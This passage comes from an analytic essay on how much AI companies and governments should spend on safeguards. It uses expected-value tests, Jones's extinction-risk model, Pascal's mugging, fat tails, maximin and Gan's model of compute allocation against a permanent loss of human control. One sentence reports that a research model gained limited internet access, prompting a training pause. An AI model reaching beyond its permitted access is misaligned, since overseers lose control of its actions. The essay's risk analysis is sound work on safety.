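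The benefit also shrinks. Customers who leave use a model without the safeguard, so it protects fewer people than the company planned. Much of the harm from a collapse would fall on outsiders, so the company weighs its larger *C* against a smaller *L* than society's.

If every company had to adopt the same safeguard, customers would have no unprotected rival to move to, and each company would pay only the $100 million or so. This is why Leike says that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards. EA Forum lists two ways to get developers to pay the tax: coordinating them and persuading them individually. Another option is to make the tax so small that few customers notice it, as Anthropic has nearly done with its classifiers.

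Delay affects competitors in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause didn't apply to products already on sale, so its main effect was a possible delay to later models of up to eleven days, or 3% of a year. That delay would matter little to most users, but it could mean that OpenAI released a model after a competitor instead of before. OpenAI accepted that risk even though no rule bound its rivals, so competition doesn't rule out every time tax. The pause is weak evidence about longer delays, such as the extra 50% in Yudkowsky's proposition, which could make a company lose its place in the market.

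## Expected value when losses far exceed costs

A safeguard can be worth buying even if the failure it would prevent is very unlikely, as long as the loss would be large enough compared with the cost. Economists have used this reasoning to argue for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety. Critics object that the same reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending on almost any danger.

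### The break-even probability

The safeguard in the invented example costs $0.2 billion and halves the chance of a $1,000 billion loss. It breaks even when *p* is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A company that puts *p* at 1% would value the safeguard at $5 billion, 25 times its cost. The break-even probability doubles if *C* doubles, and halves if *r* or *L* doubles.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
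|---|---|
| No change | 0.04% |
| The loss is $10,000 billion | 0.004% |
| The cost is $0.4 billion | 0.08% |
| The safeguard removes a tenth of the risk | 0.2% |
| The loss is $100 billion | 0.4% |
| The last three changes together | 4% |

A company can usually estimate *C* fairly well, but it could easily be wrong about *r* or *L* by a factor of ten. Three unfavourable changes raise the threshold a hundredfold here, so a company that is sure *p* exceeds 0.04% may still lack a good case for the safeguard. If the safeguard removed less than 1/5,000 of the risk, it would not be worth its price even if collapse were certain.

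The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $10 billion of the $1,000 billion loss, its break-even probability is 4%, a hundred times society's.

### Averaging over uncertain probabilities

A company that doesn't know *p* can still use the basic test. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that *p* is 10%, and that otherwise *p* is zero. If *p* is 10%, the safeguard is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000 billion, or $50 billion. A 10% chance of a $50 billion benefit is worth $5 billion, exactly as much as if the company knew that *p* was 1%. In general,

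average of (*p* × *r* × *L*) = average *p* × average of (*r* × *L*)

provided that *p* is independent of *r* and *L*. (If safeguards tend to fail on the most dangerous models, this overstates the benefit.)

Being almost sure there is no danger is therefore not always enough to reject a safeguard. A sceptic who is 99% sure that *p* is zero, but thinks it would otherwise be 10%, has an average estimate of 0.1%, which is still above the threshold. To reject the safeguard, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.6% sure that *p* is zero.

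High estimates affect an average much more than low ones. If a company gives equal weight to an adviser who says 1 in 10,000 and another who says 1 in 6, its average is about 8.3%. Doubling the higher estimate would raise the average by more than 8 percentage points, while cutting the lower one to zero would barely change it. A company that uses averages therefore has to be especially careful about whose high estimates it accepts.

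The result holds for a single choice. Suppose the company will release ten models that all have the same unknown *p*. If *p* is certainly 1%, the chance of at least one collapse is about 9.6%. If there is a 10% chance that *p* is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero, the chance of at least one collapse is only about 6.5%, because the collapses would be concentrated in the bad case. The spread of possible values also matters if the company can learn more before choosing.

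The result also assumes that the company is risk-neutral. Ordinary risk aversion gives a large loss more weight, but for one event of a fixed size, the average *p* is still the only probability the company needs. A company that dislikes not knowing the odds, however, would not treat the two cases as equal.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), applies expected-value reasoning to a whole economy. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

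The model has a typical person who receives income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, *c*. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or benefit, of consumption during the period, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*. *V* is the value of life after the period, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less now in return for a better chance of survival.

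Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk according to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α measures how well the spending works. To choose a value for α, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk society would eliminate by spending an entire year's GDP. This fraction is ξ. If society spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for *T* years, the formula becomes

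δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(*sT*)]

In the basic test's terms, δ₀ corresponds to *p*, and *r* is φ × [1 − (1 − ξ)^(*sT*)], which rises more and more slowly as spending increases. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1%, φ and ξ at 0.5, and *T* at 10 years. Jones explains in later slides that spending one year's GDP would then reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would reduce it only to 0.625%.

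The remaining input is the value of life, $10 million, which is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. Jones reduces this because the risk comes ten years from now, when a 40-year-old who expects to live 40 more years will have only 30 left. After discounting, the value is about 120 times yearly consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

Society should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety that dollar would buy. In some cases even the first dollar isn't worth spending. This happens when approximately

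ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The first dollar buys roughly $3 worth of safety. If δ₀ were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if either φ or ξ is five times smaller.

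| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the initial risk (δ₀ = 0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the initial risk (δ₀ = 2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove less of the risk (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Spending is more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Society also values one future generation of equal size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

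At baseline, society spends about 1.6 years' worth of GDP over the decade and removes a third of the risk. If the effectiveness of spending, ξ, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the best share of GDP to spend falls, because a smaller budget already removes most of the risk that spending can remove.

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. But φ and ξ are assumptions, since there are no data on how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove. The model also takes the development of AI as given, so it doesn't count any benefits society would lose if safety measures slowed AI down.

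### Why the average answer isn't the best answer

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. δ₀ ranged from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, *T* from 5 to 20 years, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the upper limit of δ₀ to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

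The 8.1% figure is the average of the best budgets across runs, each calculated for a society that knows its own δ₀, φ and ξ. It is generally not the best budget for a society that has to choose without knowing these values.

Jones's results can illustrate the difference. Suppose δ₀ is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and everything else is at baseline. A society that knew δ₀ was zero would spend nothing, and one that knew it was 2% would spend 23.2% of GDP, so the average of the two budgets is 11.6%. A society that doesn't know should act on the average risk, which is 1%, and spend 15.8%. Spending nothing would be right in half the cases, but it would still be a bad choice without knowing which case applies. For the same reason, the 33.1% of runs with no spending don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that a society facing this uncertainty should spend nothing.

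Climate economists have run into this problem before. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain that in such simulations only the modeller is uncertain, while the policymaker inside the model always knows the truth. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared the two approaches in a standard climate model and found that averaging could give the wrong answer about whether uncertainty calls for stricter or looser policy.

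### From a whole economy to one safeguard

A company can't use Jones's percentages to decide whether to buy a particular safeguard, because δ₀ is the risk from all AI systems together, and φ and ξ describe everything that society might do about it. A company could accept that society should spend 15.8% of GDP and still not know whether that spending should include a certain filter or training method.

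Jones's value for a life is easier to carry over. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. A safeguard costing $0.2 billion would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16 million. No experiment could detect such a small change, so the company would have to rely on an argument about how the safeguard works.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a decision closer to the company's own. An AI company starts with 50% of its computing power going to making models more capable, 5% to making them safer and 45% to serving customers. It can move computing power to safety from either of the other two uses, and Gan measures the loss in both cases by the services customers go without. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research is finished and its computing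 power becomes available to customers.

Which source is cheaper depends on how much customers would gain on that day. In the baseline case, the company should take the extra computing power from customers if they would later receive more than 63.5% of the total. Otherwise it should also slow its capability research.

In one scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Giving up 11.5% of customer services during the 18 months of fastest progress, and spending most heavily on safety early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. These reductions correspond to *r* values of about 0.32 and 0.44, but they come from Gan's assumptions about how safety research works, not from measurements. They also apply to safety research as a whole, so the company would still need evidence about the individual safeguard.

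### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* evaluates actual measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and Shulman and Thornley expect them to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate from Toby Ord's estimates that this chance is now about 1.85% per decade, so *r* is only about 0.05.

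The benefit to the United States follows in a few steps.

- A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so a 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
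- Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The measures are therefore worth their cost even under these mostly conservative assumptions. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost with a life valued at $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

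The weakest step is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of our world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, and the conservative calculation fails if the true figure is below about 1 in 1,600. We can also learn little from the case about AI safeguards in particular, because at most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics.

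*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to several dangers, including AI, with lower forecasts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. Removing 1% of that risk would be worth about $8.4 billion to the US government, though the author had not checked the calculation. At that rate, a $0.2 billion safeguard would break even if it removed about 1/4,200 of the risk. Whether one safeguard in one company's model could do that depends largely on how much of the world's AI risk comes from that model.

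### How much depends on risk aversion

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how great a risk of immediate extinction a society should accept in return for very fast economic growth. In their main example, the economy grows by 30% a year with transformative AI and 1.75% without it, and society discounts future utility by 3% a year. The answer depends heavily on θ, a measure of risk aversion that describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

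| Risk aversion (θ) | Greatest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so endless growth is worth a great risk. When θ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling, and people close to it can gain little from growth but could lose everything in an extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic and conclude that society should develop such an AI only if it is almost completely safe.

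The low figures also depend on how close people already are to the greatest possible utility. Growiec and Prettner describe consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a yearly amount in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. With θ at 1.5, people would already have more than 99.5% of the greatest possible utility. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%.

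The risk people would accept also depends on the kind of benefit. Jones's slides summarise an earlier model in which people with a θ of 2 or 3 would accept an extinction risk of at most 2% in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved death rates, even people with a θ of 3 would accept about 25%, because they care about their risk of dying from any cause. *C* should therefore include the lives lost when a safeguard delays medical advances.

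Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, if AI development can't be stopped, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even when θ is 1. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up for such a cut in about seven years. But the result depends on that growth, so it doesn't show what a company or government can afford today.

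### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should live as believers. If God exists, they gain an infinite reward, which outweighs any finite sacrifice as long as the probability that God exists isn't zero. Yudkowsky later described a version without infinity, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile.

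The basic test has the same weakness, because anyone who wants to justify a safeguard can assume a larger *L*. With a loss of $1,000 billion, the safeguard in the example is worth its cost if *p* is at least 1 in 2,500. If *L* is instead the lives of 8 billion people at $10 million each, a *p* of 1 in 200 million is enough. Including all the people who might live in the future would lower the threshold much further, and the argument would then support nearly any measure that someone could connect to extinction.

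Shulman and Thornley raise a similar objection to basing public policy on the value of future generations. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today to reduce the risk of that loss very slightly. They might pay researchers large salaries not to work on technologies that are only slightly dangerous, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits that ordinary cost-benefit analysis allows.

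### Weitzman's fat tails

In Pascal's mugging, the stranger chooses how large the stakes are. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that a similar problem can arise from ordinary scientific uncertainty. The problem involves fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls relatively slowly as they get worse.

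Suppose the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 1 in 10, the chance of one above $100 billion is 1 in 100, and so on. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add about $2.3 billion to the expected loss, and each tenfold range after that adds the same amount. If the losses have no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail can also give a finite expected loss, as it would here if the probability fell a hundredfold instead of tenfold with each tenfold increase in the loss.

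Weitzman's result depends on utility as well as the size of the losses. The less people have, the more they value each additional unit of consumption, so outcomes that leave them with almost nothing have a large effect on expected value. Weitzman argues that we can't learn enough from experience to rule such outcomes out, because we have observed so few extreme events. For climate change, he used admittedly crude figures of a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Under his assumptions, an extra unit of consumption in the future has an infinite expected value, and standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

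Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as agencies set a value on a life, but the answer depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Nordhaus (2010) replied that the infinite result arises only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, found that even where Weitzman's method applies, society should spend only a finite amount on protection. One explanation is that only the first small amount of consumption that people can guarantee themselves in the worst case has infinite value, and anything beyond it has finite value.

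For AI, nobody has enough data to know how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. The number of people alive limits the number of deaths, so the expected loss is finite if only those deaths count. But the expected loss could still depend mostly on the worst outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest.

### How good are the replies?

One reply is that utility has an upper limit, so neither a stranger's threat nor a catastrophe can count for an unlimited amount. This rules out infinite values, but any particular limit has problems. If the limit is the value of everyone now alive, a 1 in 200 million chance still justifies the safeguard in the example. If the limit is $1 trillion, extinction counts as no worse than 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, which few people would accept. A limit on the benefits of consumption can also strengthen the case for safety. In Growiec and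 Prettner's model, people with a θ above 1 accept so little risk of extinction because of this limit.

People might instead ignore or reduce probabilities that have little evidence behind them. This works well against the mugger, whose word is the only evidence for the threat. If the mugger makes the threat a thousand times bigger, people can reasonably think it more than a thousand times less likely to be true, which lowers the expected benefit of paying.

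A fixed cut-off is harder to defend. A company that ignored every probability below 1 in a million would ignore a 1 in 2.5 billion chance that any single action by its model causes a collapse. Over a million actions, those chances add up to 1 in 2,500, the break-even probability in the example. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the whole decision, not to each part.

Reducing a probability because it is uncertain can also count the same doubt twice. A company might arrive at 1% because it sees a 10% chance that *p* is 10% and a 90% chance that there is no danger. The 1% already includes its doubt about whether the danger exists, so the company needs another reason to cut the figure further, such as a suspicion that its advisers exaggerate.

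A third reply concerns rival risks. Pascal's critics point out that a different god might punish people for believing in Pascal's, and the two possibilities could cancel out. Similarly, a safeguard with a tiny chance of preventing a collapse might also have a tiny chance of causing one. When the claimed chance of preventing a collapse is 1 in 100 million, nobody can say which chance is greater. When it is 1 in 5,000, as at break-even in the example, a 1 in a million chance of causing one hardly matters. Rival risks are therefore a good reason to disregard extremely small chances of benefit but not moderate ones.

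Other uses of the money matter however likely the failure is. If several safeguards protect against the same loss, a larger *L* multiplies the value of each by the same factor, so the best one for a limited budget is still the one with the largest *p* × *r* per dollar. A very large loss may be a reason to spend more on safety, but not to choose one of these safeguards over another.

Many people who worry about AI say the probabilities aren't tiny. Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify action on a large economic scale. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, and paying for safer cars is widely considered rational.

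If the 1% is right, this is a good answer for AI safety as a whole, but the chance that any one safeguard prevents a catastrophe is much smaller. Suppose AI poses a 1% risk, one company's model accounts for a twentieth of it, and a safeguard removes a tenth of that model's share. The chance that the safeguard prevents a catastrophe is then 1 in 20,000. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $50 million, a quarter of the price in the example.

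The small chance that any one safeguard makes a difference doesn't make the reasoning Pascalian, though. If the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package were spread evenly over its cost, each $200 million would reduce the risk by only 1 in 2 million. That reduction would still be worth about $320 million, and 2,000 of them would add up to the full 1 in 1,000. Similarly, seat belts are worthwhile even though one is very unlikely to save a life on any given trip. The comparison with Pascal is fair when even the whole programme would almost certainly make no difference, or when the only argument for it is the size of the stakes.

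The case for the safeguard in the example doesn't depend on vast stakes. The $1 trillion loss it guards against is a small fraction of the $16 trillion that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States, according to one estimate Shulman and Thornley cite. To justify the safeguard, the company needs a good reason to believe that *p* is above 1 in 2,500.

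## Deciding without a trusted probability

A company may have no good reason to think *p* is above or below the break-even probability. Some decision theorists think it should then use a rule that doesn't need a probability. Others reply that every choice implies a probability anyway.

### Is deep uncertainty real?

Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers can't agree on, or can't justify, any probability for the outcomes. This is close to what Knight called uncertainty. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave examples including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date when a new invention would become obsolete. On these matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He meant that people have no numbers at all for these events, which is worse than having numbers they don't trust.

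Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, describes several later versions of this view before rejecting it. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend it to pandemics, nuclear war and robots subjugating humans. They think we can only tell stories about these possibilities. The social theorist Jon Elster says a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on it.

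Phillips-Robins thinks deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for policymakers. One argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, even if they refuse to state one. For example, someone who takes the New York subway to work must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it tomorrow is negligible, even if they insist that nobody can know that chance.

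By this reasoning, a company that turns down the $0.2 billion safeguard in the running example acts as if *p* is below 1 in 2,500, and a company that buys it acts as if *p* is above that. The choice shows only which side of the threshold the company is on, not whether it has any evidence for being there. The inference also assumes that the company compares expected values. A company that follows another rule could make the same choice without any view about *p*.

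Another argument is that choosing prices that obey the laws of probability protects people from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a model collapses, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1, whatever happens. The buyer would avoid this guaranteed loss if the two prices added up to $1.

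The usual objection is that people can decline to bet. Someone might buy either ticket for 30 cents or less, sell either for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, even though their probability of collapse is a range from 30% to 70% rather than a single number.

Phillips-Robins answers that people can decline a bet but can't avoid making decisions. A person whose friend suggests a restaurant during a Covid-19 outbreak has to go or stay away. Likewise, a government that does nothing about a danger has chosen a policy, and society is worse off if it chose badly.

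This shows that everyone has to choose, but not that they need a single probability to do so. The person with the 30% to 70% range could, for example, choose the option with the least bad worst case. They might regret the result, but a bad result from one decision isn't the guaranteed loss that makes accepting a Dutch book irrational.

Phillips-Robins has a better reply to critics who say human biases make such probabilities worthless. The same biases affect intuitions and rules of thumb, so policymakers don't avoid them by refusing to give a number. With numerical estimates, policymakers can at least study and improve them.

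Nobody can justify a particular *p* for a new model, so deep uncertainty is a fair description of the evidence about it. Whether that is a reason to change how we choose depends on how good the alternative methods are.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known alternative in law is the precautionary principle. It holds that if an activity could cause serious and irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Lawyers have applied it mainly to the environment and to potentially harmful technologies.

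In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with states' duty to protect the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires.

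Even if this legal argument is right, it doesn't settle which safeguard a developer should buy or how much to pay for it. Phillips-Robins makes the same complaint about pandemic policy, where there are many possible precautions, some of them incompatible, and the principle implies little more than that the government should do something. A developer needs a more exact rule to get a definite answer.

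### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

The safeguard in the running example halves the chance of a collapse that would cost $1,000 billion. Suppose the company knows only that the collapse either would or would not occur without the safeguard. If it would, the safeguard still leaves a half chance of collapse, which the company counts as an expected loss of $500 billion. The example leaves the safeguard's cost as *C* to show the most that a company following each rule would pay.

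| Total loss, in $ billion | Collapse would occur without the safeguard | Collapse would not occur | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 500 + *C* | *C* | 500 + *C* |
| Do not adopt | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under maximin, the company adopts the safeguard if 500 + *C* is less than 1,000, so *C* must be below $500 billion.

Under minimax regret, the company compares each entry with the best one in the same column. If it adopts the safeguard and collapse would not have occurred, its regret is *C*. If it doesn't adopt the safeguard and collapse occurs, its regret is 1,000 − (500 + *C*), or 500 − *C*. The company therefore adopts the safeguard if *C* is less than 500 − *C*, or below $250 billion.

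A company that compares expected values adopts the safeguard if *C* is below *p* × $500 billion. This rule gives the same answer as maximin when *p* is 1 and the same answer as minimax regret when *p* is 1/2. In this two-state case, a company that uses either maximin or minimax regret to avoid guessing a probability therefore acts like one that has guessed a high probability. A company that put *p* at 1% would pay at most $5 billion for the same safeguard.

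Both rules can use partial knowledge. Suppose the company accepts that *p* lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, the range that Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave for human extinction. Under maximin it would use the top of the range and pay up to about $83 billion. Under minimax regret it would use the midpoint, about 8.3%, and pay up to about $42 billion. The highest estimate largely determines both answers, as it would an average.

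The answers also depend on how the company describes the possibilities. The table averages over the half chance that the safeguard fails, whereas a stricter version of maximin considers only the worst possible outcome of each choice. With the safeguard, the worst outcome is paying *C* and suffering the collapse anyway, for a total loss of $1,000 billion plus *C*, compared with $1,000 billion without it. A company using strict maximin would therefore reject this safeguard however small *C* is.

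Under minimax regret, the answer changes in the opposite direction. If the company treats "the safeguard would work" and "the safeguard would fail" as separate possibilities, its largest regret from not adopting becomes 1,000 − *C*, and it should pay up to $500 billion instead of $250 billion. The safeguard is the same in both versions, so a company that relies on these rules should check whether its answer changes when the possibilities are described differently.

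### When the worst case is a poor guide

Economists widely rejected the philosopher John Rawls's version of maximin because it implies infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem with a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Millions of people might take it, so the worst case is very bad, and a regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

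Supporters could say that a regulator should ignore dangers below some level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that setting this level requires probabilities. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear power plant accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not be. Anyone who can make these comparisons could use the same probabilities in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

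Maximin also cannot rank options that all leave some chance of the same disaster. No policy rules out a terrible pandemic, for example, so all policies have the same worst case, even if some make it much less likely. Maximin has the same problem with AI safeguards, because none is perfect.

Another difficulty, raised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that acting and not acting often both risk catastrophe. Research on pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. AI might cure the worst human diseases or destroy humanity, so the precautionary principle seems to forbid both building it and not building it.

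In the running example, suppose the safeguard would delay a model that has a small chance of leading to a medical treatment worth $2,000 billion, and that a long enough delay would lose the treatment. The worst case with the safeguard now includes losing $2,000 billion, twice the cost of a collapse. Under maximin, the choice switches from adopting the safeguard to rejecting it, however unlikely the treatment is.

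Maximin is therefore most defensible when the worst outcome is far worse than any harm the safeguard could do, the safeguard greatly reduces it, and the safeguard's cost is known and modest. A filter that adds about 1% to a company's computing costs can come close to meeting these conditions. A long halt to AI development doesn't, because giving up medical advances could also lead to many deaths. Even with the filter, maximin gives the company a reason to buy only if the company is prepared to treat the danger as a serious possibility.

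Phillips-Robins concludes that US government agencies should estimate costs and benefits as far as they can, even for extreme risks. But expected values can be misleading when they depend on tiny probabilities or fat tails, so agencies should also explain in words why a policy makes sense. A company could do the same by publishing its range for *p* and explaining how it expects the safeguard to prevent a collapse. Outsiders could then criticise the explanation even without a better estimate of *p*.

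### Robust decision making

Analysts of climate change and natural disasters often use another method, robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures, using several measures of success, and look for one that does acceptably well in most of those futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Suppose the company can do nothing, buy the $0.2 billion safeguard that halves the risk, or buy a $20 billion safeguard that removes 90% of it. The table gives the regret from each choice in four hypothetical futures, again assuming a loss of $1,000 billion.

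| Regret, in $ billion | Do nothing | $0.2 billion safeguard | $20 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 0.01% | 0 | 0.15 | 19.9 |
| *p* is 1% | 4.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| *p* is 10% | 70 | 20.2 | 0 |
| *p* is 10%, but both safeguards work only a fifth as well | 9.8 | 0 | 11.8 |

If the company accepts any regret below $4 billion, the cheap safeguard is acceptable in three futures and each of the other options in only one. The table also shows that the cheap safeguard does badly when the danger is high and strong protection works, so the company can look for evidence of that combination.

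Minimax regret instead narrowly favors the expensive safeguard, whose largest regret is $19.9 billion, compared with $20.2 billion for the cheap one. Robust decision making also involves hidden probabilities, because counting futures gives each the same weight. An analyst who added ten more futures with a *p* of 10% and effective safeguards would make the expensive option look more robust. The method is more useful for finding out what a choice depends on than for deciding between closely matched options.

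Ziosi and colleagues report that this and other formal methods for choosing between options are largely untested for the most advanced AI systems. They also consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit, because it has trouble with high uncertainty, effects on the public and harms that are hard to quantify. They list the choice of method as an open problem.

Older industries often set a limit on risk instead of weighing each decision separately. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. With such a limit, engineers don't have to put a price on a crash, but they still need a trustworthy probability to compare with the limit.

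### Gan's test of rules chosen in advance

Gan also applies minimax regret to how an AI company's computing power is divided among capability research, safety research and customers. In this problem, a regulator has to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it builds up with every month that people use a powerful model, and part comes from each step to a more powerful one. Safety research creates knowledge, *S*, that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At any time,

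danger per month = (monthly risk + risk per step × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Adding this up over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Halving *H* would cut a 75% probability to 50%, and a 25% probability to about 13%.

The model's main inputs are assumptions. The 18-month period of rapid progress and its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40%, and this assumption determines how productive safety research is in the model. It also assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and, in the main case, that the danger ends with the 18-month period.

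Gan then considers 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some, the research is only a quarter or half as productive as in the main case. In others, its lessons become less useful as models grow stronger, the danger continues after the period ends, or safety work also makes models more capable. For each version, Gan finds the best fixed division of computing power for a regulator who knows that version is true. The regret of any other division is how much it raises the probability of catastrophe compared with the best one. The regulator, who doesn't know which version is true, picks the feasible division whose largest regret across the 13 versions is smallest.

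When customers may lose 11.5% of their services over the period, and can use any computing power that becomes free at the end, the chosen division gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't improve capability, this division's regret is zero to two decimal places. Not knowing how productive safety research is causes almost no loss in these versions, because the best division of the budget is nearly the same in all of them.

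The regret is much larger, up to 5.9 percentage points, when safety work also speeds up capability. The safety work then costs customers less than the regulator had allowed for, and an informed regulator would have spent the difference on more safety. Finding out in advance whether this effect exists would reduce the worst regret to zero, whereas finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all.

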